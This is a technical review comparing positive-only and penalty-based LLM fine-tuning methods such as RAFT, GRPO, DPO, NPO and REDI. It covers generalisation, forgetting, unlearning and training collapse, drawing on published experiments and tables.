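POPO scores below GRPO if any one of these parts is removed. Its lead may therefore come from the stabilising parts, which might help GRPO just as much, but Xu and Fang did not test GRPO with them. They did try adding wrong rollouts to POPO, which lowered its score, but that version rewarded the wrong answers instead of penalising them, so the result doesn't show whether penalties would help.

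POPO's weighting is also odd for a method meant to do without penalties, because it weights each correct answer by the probability the model already gives it. For long answers, this can put nearly all the weight on one. If two correct solutions have 300 tokens each, and the model gives one a probability only 1% higher per token, that solution gets about 95% of the weight. One would expect this to reduce variety, but equal weights did worse in the ablation.

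### When the good examples aren't good enough

RAFT and POPO work because a verifier can pick out good answers for the model to copy from among its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) instead studies training data in which even the better examples are worse than what the model would write itself.

The pairs of responses came from models weaker than the one being trained. That model was trained either to imitate the better response in each pair or, using DPO, to prefer it to the worse one. The scores are averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

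| Model | Before training | Imitating the better response | DPO on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the responses pulled both models down towards the level of the weaker writers. DPO on the same responses produced small gains, so the useful information was in the difference between the responses.

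A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues illustrates the mechanism. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 5.9 bold headings per response. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When DPO trained it to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original number almost unchanged. The contrast within each pair taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

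The method also worked in a realistic setting. Tülu 3 is an openly documented set of models whose developers built their preference data with much larger models and had GPT-4o choose the best responses. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests, and trained it to prefer the outputs of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model averaged 63.4, although the larger Qwen model averaged only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 data gave 63.0.

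Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier learning from two flawed teachers. Training the student towards the more accurate teacher and away from the less accurate one moves it partly in the right direction, however weak both teachers are. The teachers' errors add noise, but in a problem with many dimensions that noise rarely aligns with the student's own errors. The student therefore usually improves if training stops before it fits the noise.

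DPO can make a model worse even when the preferred response is better than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues found this when they trained the same model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's outputs to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and they suspect that this hurt because both were much better than what the model could write. Imitation avoids this problem, and in their tests it helped whenever the examples came from a stronger model.

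These results don't count against RAFT on problems with a reliable verifier, because the correct rollouts it trains on are by construction better than the model's average. They matter more for tasks where nobody can supply an excellent answer but someone can tell which of two mediocre ones is better. Positive-only training on the better answers would then hold the model back, and the penalty half of the update lets it improve beyond them.

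### What a fair comparison holds fixed

None of these experiments changes the penalties and nothing else. To isolate their effect, a comparison would need to match the following:

- **Problems and their weights.** Both methods need the same problems, and hard ones should count equally in both. In Chaudhry's mixed set, hard problems supplied 7% of RFT's training examples.
- **Rollouts.** Matching their number still leaves the training unequal, because a positive-only method discards some of them. From 19,200 rollouts on the mixed set, RFT trained on 7,961 in about 2,000 updates, and GRPO trained on all of them in 300. Researchers can't equalise rollouts, training examples and updates all at once, so they should report all three.
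- **Freshness.** Both methods should sample from the current model equally often and use the same corrections for ageing rollouts. Those corrections alone were worth 3.8 points to RAFT on Qwen, many times its final distance from GRPO.
- **Tuning.** Each method needs its own search for a good learning rate, and any stabilising parts should be available to both.
- **Training length.** RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO early and behind it later, so a short experiment would have picked a different winner. Whole learning curves are more informative than one final score.

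The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because it removed the wrong rollouts from DAPO and changed nothing else. Performance fell slightly on mathematics but much more on the logic puzzles.

Removing penalties this way also makes the average update smaller. On the puzzles, the reduction was below 2% at the start, so it can't explain much of the early difference, though it may matter more as the model improves.

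Researchers could remove this last difference by rescaling the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 25% of the time, GRPO gives correct rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Davis and Recht showed that the average update depends on the difference between the two, which is 2.31. With large groups of fresh rollouts, a positive-only method that gave correct rollouts +2.31 and wrong ones 0 would therefore have nearly the same average update as GRPO. Any remaining gap in performance would have to come from noise, clipping or the reuse of old rollouts. None of the experiments described here tested this method.

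## Do bad examples help on unfamiliar problems?

Most experiments that compare positive-only training with full training test the model on problems much like those it trained on. A robust model should also handle different kinds of problems and keep the abilities it had before training. Penalties sometimes help with unfamiliar problems, but there is little evidence that a model needs them to keep its earlier abilities.

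### Judging unfamiliar programs

Venkatkrishna and colleagues designed the Aletheia experiments to test how well different training methods work when conditions change. Each model was given a programming problem and a list of two to five programs, and had to pick the only fully correct one. Small language models wrote the programs in the 50,000 training lists, and each wrong program passed at most half of its tests.

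The tests used new programming problems and changed one thing at a time. In one test set, much larger models had written the programs. In another, the programs contained misleading claims, such as a comment in the correct program reporting an error. In a third, the wrong programs were nearly right, passing 70% to 90% of their tests. The table gives the percentage of lists on which the model picked the correct program, first for RAFT and then for GRPO. Random guessing would score 32.1%.

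| Programs in the test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 34.8 / 49.6 | 60.9 / 74.8 | 75.6 / 88.0 |
| From stronger models | 31.9 / 46.1 | 52.0 / 67.3 | 66.0 / 83.7 |
| With misleading claims | 29.1 / 41.0 | 49.2 / 65.0 | 62.0 / 83.7 |
| Wrong ones nearly right | 33.7 / 40.7 | 48.8 / 53.1 | 65.2 / 66.8 |
| Average | 32.3 / 44.4 | 52.7 / 65.1 | 67.2 / 80.5 |

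GRPO's average lead of about 12.6 points hardly changed with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, though, its lead grew from 12 points to 22 on programs with misleading claims and shrank from 7 points to less than 2 on nearly correct programs.

On the misleading claims, the largest model scored 13.5 points lower than on familiar programs when trained with RAFT, but only 4.4 points lower when trained with GRPO. On programs from stronger models, the drops were 9.5 points for RAFT and 4.4 for GRPO. So the GRPO version, which was trained with penalties, started with a higher score and also dropped less when the programs changed. The smallest model showed no such pattern, but its RAFT version was already close to guessing, so its score could not fall much.

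GRPO may have gained so little on nearly correct programs because the training lists contained none. Penalties can only discourage mistakes that the model makes in training, and these models were trained to reject badly wrong programs.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also had the models compare the programs in each list in pairs, and ranked the programs by wins. They scored the ranking with Kendall's tau, which here is 100 for a perfect order and 0 for an uninformative one. RAFT trailed GRPO by 7.2 points in the smallest model, 11.7 in the middle one and 10.8 in the largest, so the gap did not grow steadily with size, although they describe it as doing so. Models trained with the two methods ranked nearly correct programs about equally well.

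Training on correct rollouts also became less stable as the models grew. The training reward rose steadily for the smallest RAFT model, but levelled off and sometimes fell for the larger ones. The reward under GRPO kept improving.

### How much of the gap is due to penalties?

Some of GRPO's lead came from finishing its answers. If a response contained no readable choice, it counted as wrong. GRPO penalised such responses, while RAFT merely dropped them. Dividing each accuracy by the share of readable answers gives a rough idea of how well the models chose when they did choose:

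| RAFT / GRPO, in percent | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 73 / 99 | 85 / 93 | 97 / 96 |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 44 / 45 | 62 / 70 | 69 / 84 |

By this measure, GRPO made the largest model much better at choosing, but the smallest gained almost nothing beyond finishing its answers more often. The comparison isn't exact, because models probably leave more answers unfinished on harder lists. Using this measure also changes the result for nearly correct programs, where almost 10% of the largest GRPO model's answers were unreadable. Its lead was about 7 points among readable answers, instead of 2.

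The details of positive-only training mattered as much as the penalties. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with RAFT scored 51.2% when it learned from every correct rollout, and 67.2% when it used at most five of the 16 rollouts for each list. That cap added 16 points without any penalty, which is more than the remaining 13-point gap between RAFT and GRPO. It works much like the limit Chaudhry suggested to stop easy problems from dominating the training data.

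A third variant, RAFT++, scored 60.4%. If it collected new rollouts after every update, as the other variants did, its corrections for older rollouts had almost no effect, and much of its nine-point lead over plain RAFT may be chance. Venkatkrishna and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs with different random seeds.

In a repeat of the comparison with another model, Olmo3-7B, GRPO's lead on programs from stronger models fell to 5.4 points. Its lead was 8.9 points on familiar programs and 4.9 on those with misleading claims. Penalties therefore improved this model's accuracy in general, but they helped no more on unfamiliar programs than on familiar ones.

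The gap was also small in a more practical test, where the models chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems. Random choice would have solved 15.6% of the problems and perfect choice 26.2%. The largest RAFT model solved 23.3% and the largest GRPO model 24.8%. Chaudhry's pre-registered comparison was inconclusive on unfamiliar problems.

### Steps that only look useful

Penalties might help on new problems because a solution can contain bad steps and still reach the correct answer. Suppose a model calculates the price of three items at £4 each, and rounds the price to the nearest pound before multiplying. Rounding doesn't change the price, so the verifier accepts the answer, and positive-only training makes the whole solution more probable, including the rounding. When the items cost £4.60 each, the same step produces a wrong answer. If the training set includes problems like that,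 failed solutions will contain the rounding step more often than successful ones, and penalties will make it less likely.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues tested this explanation on school and competition mathematics. They first trained 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled solutions from the trained models and used the correct ones as training data. This worked as well as doubling the number of synthetic problems. But when they kept adding correct solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

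To check whether bad steps were responsible, they added more of them, choosing steps after which the model usually failed and inserting them into solutions that still ended with the right answer. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them and often produced more such steps itself.

Training on wrong solutions helped only when it took account of where they went wrong. Standard DPO, which paired whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, gave no improvement. Setlur and colleagues therefore estimated the value of each step by completing the solution several times from that point. If Q_i is the chance of success after step i, the advantage of that step is

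$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

A step's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success, so a step that cuts that chance from 70% to 20% has an advantage of −0.5. For each wrong solution, the researchers found the first step at which the chance of success was lowest, and used the solution through that step as the rejected example in DPO. The model then learned from the mistake without also learning to avoid everything that came after it.

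This method matched the effect of having eight times as many synthetic problems, or about four times as many when compared with training on the model's own correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate fell slowly with more data, roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore cuts errors by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The test problems came from the same two collections that the synthetic problems imitated, so the result concerns new problems of a familiar kind.

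Repeated positive-only training can also remove bad steps. Suppose half of a model's solutions include a bad step, and 40% of these succeed, compared with 80% of the others. Only a third of the correct solutions then contain the step. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture and the process repeats, the step's share of correct solutions falls to 20% after the second round and 11% after the third. Setlur and colleagues collected the model's own correct solutions only once, so their training had less opportunity to remove bad steps.

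Neither reinforcing good outputs nor penalising bad ones can remove a step that does no harm on any training problem. If the rounding never leads to a wrong answer, it will be as common in successes as in failures, so penalising the failures will not selectively discourage it.

Failed solutions may also contain reasoning worth learning. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that models trained to imitate failed reasoning, without any penalty, usually did better on unfamiliar kinds of test than models trained to imitate correct reasoning.

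### Penalties or fresh samples?

Any advantage of reinforcement learning over ordinary fine-tuning could come from its penalties or from its fresh samples. The Aletheia experiments included all four combinations, with these average scores:

| Training data | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored samples, correct ones only | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| Fresh samples, correct ones only (RAFT) | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
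| Stored samples, with penalties (DPO) | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| Fresh samples, with penalties (GRPO) | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

Fresh samples and penalties both helped at every model size. Starting from stored correct samples, the smallest model gained 13.6 points from fresh samples and 2.4 from penalties, while the largest gained 8.6 and 15.3. The methods also differ in other ways, but the larger models' results in the table are hard to reconcile with the view that only the freshness of the samples matters.

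Other experiments suggest that fresh samples explain more of the benefit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly by imitating selected outputs of their own. With continual resampling, answers quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. When the model drew its samples in seven large rounds, answers shortened only a little and accuracy fell substantially. Neither version used penalties, so resampling alone made a large difference.

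*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities. Students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of the Countdown number puzzle than students trained on the teacher's. This advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

### Keeping earlier abilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning usually causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning, and penalising bad outputs is one possible reason.

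Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested that possibility directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions and measured how much it lost on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and other skills. They compared four methods:

- GRPO, which uses fresh samples and penalties.
- REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which uses fresh samples without penalties.
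- Supervised fine-tuning on fixed correct answers.
- SimPO, a relative of DPO, which used the same correct answers and penalised wrong ones from another model.

REINFORCE retained earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Fresh samples therefore reduced forgetting, and penalties made little difference. The comparison covered one task and one fairly small model.

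Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. The divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across their language-model experiments, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

They also prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, the one obtained by keeping only a model's correct samples has the smallest divergence from the model. In the earlier example, a model answers "1/2" 15% of the time, "0.5" 5% of the time and the wrong answer "2" the rest of the time. Its correct samples are 75% "1/2" and 25% "0.5", and their divergence from the model is log₂(1/0.20), or about 2.3 bits. A teacher who always writes "0.5" is just as accurate, but the divergence is log₂(1/0.05),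 or about 4.3 bits. Training on the teacher's answers would also change the model's preference for "1/2" over "0.5", which has nothing to do with correctness.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this effect in a simple one-token model and shows that entirely correct examples can disrupt earlier knowledge if training also fits their style.

Fresh samples may not be essential either. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels required the smallest change to the model, and supervised training on those fixed labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Developers can't normally calculate such labels for a language model, so sampling from the model is a practical way to stay close to it.

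### A broader test of forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with more tasks. They trained models to follow instructions (IFEval), answer knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve Countdown puzzles. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task in percentage points, then the average loss on other tasks, where a negative loss means a slight improvement. REINFORCE was again positive-only.

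| Model and new task | Supervised, larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

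Models trained with REINFORCE, without penalties, forgot almost nothing on MMLU and Countdown. On IFEval, they forgot somewhat more than models trained with GRPO, though Llama forgot much less than it did with supervised fine-tuning. The REINFORCE models also learned less than the GRPO models on every task. The missing penalties may not be the reason, because GRPO's normalisation also makes its updates larger on problems that the model rarely solves.

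Chen and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. When all the answers came from the starting model, forgetting was severe. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model matched the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. So positive-only training can preserve earlier abilities without resampling at every step.

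Training on old answers caused severe forgetting, even though Shenfeld and colleagues proved that a model's own correct answers require the smallest change. Their proof applies to the full distribution of correct answers, whereas Chen and colleagues trained repeatedly on at most five answers per problem. A model that fits a few samples closely can move far from the distribution they came from.

They also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for another explanation in the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

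### Other explanations for forgetting

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, the model's score on each task fell an average of 10.4 points from its best, compared with 2.3 with GRPO. They attribute the difference to GRPO skipping problems whose rollouts all earn the same reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the given answer even when the problem is far too hard for it.

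A positive-only method could skip the same problems, so this explanation doesn't show that penalties are necessary. It also fits poorly with one of Lai and colleagues' own results. Forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5 when they removed the problems that the model seemed unable to solve.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may explain part of the gap Lai and colleagues found, because they used a rate ten times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for GRPO. In the distillation experiments of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, forgetting depended more on the learning rate than on the source of the training text. But the learning rate can't explain all of the gap. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, and those trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less at the same level of performance on the new task. Chen and colleagues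 found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but left the model worse at the new task.

Developers can also protect a model's earlier abilities by continuing to train them. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the current model answer some prompts from earlier tasks, keeps the answers that score well and adds them to the new training data as ordinary examples. This reduces forgetting without penalising bad answers. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to the answers coming from the model itself, but their quality matters too, since replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original training examples.

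## When do penalties damage the model?

In some of the experiments described earlier, models trained only on penalties got worse after hundreds of steps or ended up writing garbled text. Such damage tends to come from penalising outputs that the model hardly ever produces or that closely resemble good ones.

### Penalties that never stop

Repeated penalties have no natural stopping point, because an output's log-probability has no lower limit. Training can push an output from one in a million to one in a billion, and the push is strongest when the output has almost disappeared. This does little harm with fresh rollouts, since training rarely penalises an output that the model has stopped producing. But a fixed dataset contains the same bad outputs in every pass, so training keeps penalising them even then.

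Penalties can damage a model in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private information. A common method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the unwanted text, so it is negative-only training on fixed data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. When they trained it to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth update and then got drastically worse. When they trained it to forget 5%, its general ability soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

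Their remedy, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), replaces the log-probability with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

As in DPO, ρ compares the output's current probability with its probability under the reference model. Apart from a constant factor, this is the DPO loss without the term for the chosen output. It can't fall below zero, and its gradient is

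$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Gradient ascent has the same gradient with 1 in place of the fraction. The fraction also starts at 1, but it shrinks as the output becomes rarer than it was under the reference model:

| Output's probability compared with the reference (ρ) | Penalty strength, β = 1 | Penalty strength, β = 0.1 |
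|---|---|---|
| the same | 1 | 1 |
| a tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| a hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| a ten-billionth | almost 0 | 0.18 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because ρ refers to the whole output. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 20% less likely, the answer's probability falls by a factor of about five billion.

NPO slows the parameters' divergence but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

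The tests with invented authors checked whether each unlearned model could be statistically distinguished from one that had never seen the deleted data. Only NPO methods passed when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general ability was NPO combined with ordinary training on the data to be kept. When its two parts were weighted well, that combination passed even at 90%.

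A moderate amount of training on the retained data also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the good examples preserve sentence patterns while the penalties remove particular facts. But good examples can also have unwanted effects. Models that learned to reply "I don't know" about the deleted authors also tended to say it when asked common-sense questions.

### Where the probability goes

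*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not require developers to specify what the model should answer instead of the penalised output. The model's existing probabilities determine the replacement, and the result can be bad when the penalised output was already unlikely.

Suppose a model gives a common mistake 60% of the time, the correct answer 30%, a second correct answer 9% and a rare mistake 1%. A fixed dataset contains only the rare mistake, and training penalises it repeatedly with a step size of 1.

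| | Common mistake | Correct answer | Second correct answer | Rare mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| After one penalty | 68.3% | 25.3% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| After five penalties | 97.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.0002% |

The first penalty lowers the rare mistake's probability by less than one percentage point but raises the common mistake's by eight. The common mistake's score rises twice as much as the correct answer's because it was twice as likely, so both correct answers also lose probability to it. By the fifth penalty the rare mistake has almost no probability left, but that penalty alone cuts the correct answer's probability from 5.9% to 2.6%.

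*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and describes it in unlearning, DPO and GRPO. NPO weakens the effect. With β = 1, five NPO penalties in the example would leave the correct answer at 18.5%. Fresh sampling helps more, because the model would produce the common mistake 60 times as often as the rare one, so most penalties would apply to the common mistake, where they are useful.

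DPO usually has no fresh samples, but it makes smaller updates once it has separated the chosen and rejected responses well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle images and text, finds that this reduction is often too weak for rejected responses that are already easy to rule out. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) describes a remedy in which the model is first trained on both responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare when DPO penalises them.

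The table shows the effect of repeating one penalty in isolation. In a real run, rewards for other outputs also keep changing the probabilities, so *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against predicting the outcome of a whole run from the effect of one update.

### When the good answer falls too

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even while the DPO loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but they found that it can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

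In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt with two one-word responses. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A model scores each word by taking the dot product of the word's vector and the model's internal state, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. The score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the gap between them as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

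The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses per unsafe request, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO had to penalise one refusal in favour of another. On the training requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

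To find the pairs responsible, they measured how similar the model's internal states were for the two responses. If H⁺ is the sum of the state vectors for the preferred response and H⁻ the sum for the other one, their score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^{+}\cdot H^{-}-H^{+}\cdot H^{+}$$

The higher the score, the more the preferred response's probability fell during training. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores stopped the refusal rate from falling. Adding an imitation term for the preferred responses did too, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

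Razin and colleagues don't claim this always happens, and developers have used DPO successfully in many models. The danger is greatest when the two responses in a pair are nearly the same. Dropping such pairs loses little, because they contain little information about what to prefer.

### Near misses in GRPO

GRPO compares correct and wrong rollouts that often share most of their reasoning. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly but omits 29 when picking out the odd ones, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this solution, including the correct steps.

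Deng and colleagues measured the side effect by applying a single GRPO update for one question, recording how much the log-probability of its correct rollouts rose, and resetting the model before the next question. Some correct rollouts barely gained, and others became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties, many correct rollouts gained several times as much. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong rollouts that were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format.

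*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends this analysis to models that use search tools. According to the paper, penalising a wrong action does more harm when the action resembles a correct one and when the model had assigned it a low probability.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, reduces the penalty on the tokens of a wrong rollout that would do most to lower the correct ones. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

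| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.1 |
| Positive-only | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 41.1 |
| GRPO with NTHR | 41.9 |

On many questions, positive-only training raised the probability of the sampled correct answers more than GRPO did, but it produced a weaker model. A smaller rise in that probability is therefore not always harmful. The benefit of NTHR is also uncertain for this model, since most of its 0.8-point lead over GRPO comes from solving one more of the 30 AIME problems. But NTHR averaged higher than GRPO for every other model tested, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

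### Old mistakes and other models' mistakes

A model has less to learn from mistakes it wouldn't make. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies how this should affect the balance of rewards and penalties. Its method, AsymRE, applies the ordinary REINFORCE update to stored outputs without correcting for their age. The choice of baseline then determines where training ends up, although it makes no difference to the average update when the outputs are fresh.

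They worked out the endpoint for a model with freely adjustable scores. Take the earlier example, in which the stored answers are "1/2" 15% of the time, "0.5" 5% and the wrong answer "2" 80%. Correct answers earn 1, so the average reward is 0.2. Their formula gives these endpoints:

| Baseline | "1/2" (correct) | "0.5" (correct) | "2" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
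| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a baseline of zero, training imitates the correct answers. A baseline below zero also rewards the wrong answer, which slows progress. Raising the baseline above zero adds penalties, which gradually remove the less common correct answer. When the baseline reaches the average reward, the model abruptly settles on a single answer in nearly all cases. GRPO's baseline is exactly at this threshold because it is the group's average reward, but clipping and new rollouts normally interrupt training long before it reaches that endpoint.

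Above the tipping point, the result of training depends on the model's starting probabilities and may be worse than the stored data. Suppose 20% of the stored answers are correct, 40% are mistake A and 40% are mistake B, while the current model gives A 80% of the time, B 10% and the correct answer 10%. Penalising only the stored mistakes then makes A more likely. It raises A's score by 0.24 on average and the correct answer's by 0.08, because each penalty on B shifts most of the probability B loses to A.

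Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline somewhat below the average reward, and their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model supported this. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains why a lower baseline stabilises training. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every advantage, which is the same as adding a little imitation of all the stored outputs, right and wrong. This keeps the model close to the data it is learning from. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

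### What DeepSeek does

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a more selective rule in its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It trains with GRPO and uses each large batch of rollouts for several updates. For each rollout with a negative advantage, the training software calculates the average over its tokens of

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

where π_old is the token's probability when the model generated it. If the average exceeds a threshold, the rollout contributes no penalty. A threshold of 0.22, for example, would drop a bad rollout once its tokens had become about 20% less likely on average. Rollouts with positive advantages stay in however old they are.

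Ordinary clipping already excludes a penalised token whose own probability has fallen too far. But a token in the same rollout that has become more likely since sampling is still penalised, and more heavily. DeepSeek's rule removes the whole rollout. The measure also picks up any small differences between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software assign to the same text.

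DeepSeek says it adopted the rule because a model benefits most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it has moved away from can mislead or destabilise it. It reports that the rule made some otherwise unstable training runs more stable, but gives no measurements. It also keeps extremely unlikely tokens out of the rollouts, so training never rewards or penalises them. At the end of 2025, then, at least one leading laboratory still used penalties but restricted them to recent, plausible mistakes.

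### Weaker penalties

Reducing the strength of every penalty is simpler. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, did this with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than the one they were training. Xu and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 78,000 correct solutions. They then used 53,000 pairs of a correct solution y_w and a wrong one y_l for the same problem, with this loss:

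$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REDI}}=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Dividing by the lengths |y_w| and |y_l| stops long solutions from dominating. With α = 0, the model only learns to imitate the correct solutions. With α = 1, rewards and penalties have equal weight, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates, with both solutions in a pair rapidly becoming less likely. REDI (Reinforcement Distillation) uses an α between 0 and 1.

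They developed it after finding a trade-off between stability and accuracy in DPO. With β = 0.001, DPO reached 80.9% on MATH-500 and then collapsed. With β = 0.1, it stayed stable but reached only 78.3%.

REDI averaged 49.5% on five tests, compared with 45.8% for imitation alone. More imitation would probably not have closed the gap, because its benefit had levelled off after about five passes through the data. REDI also matched a model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples.

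REDI's success with another model's mistakes seems to conflict with Arnal and colleagues' advice, but the first stage may explain it. After imitating thousands of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the small model wrote in a similar way, so the wrong solutions were closer to mistakes it might make itself. But a smaller α doesn't remove the danger. The log-probability of the wrong solution can still fall without limit, and REDI made only one pass over the pairs.

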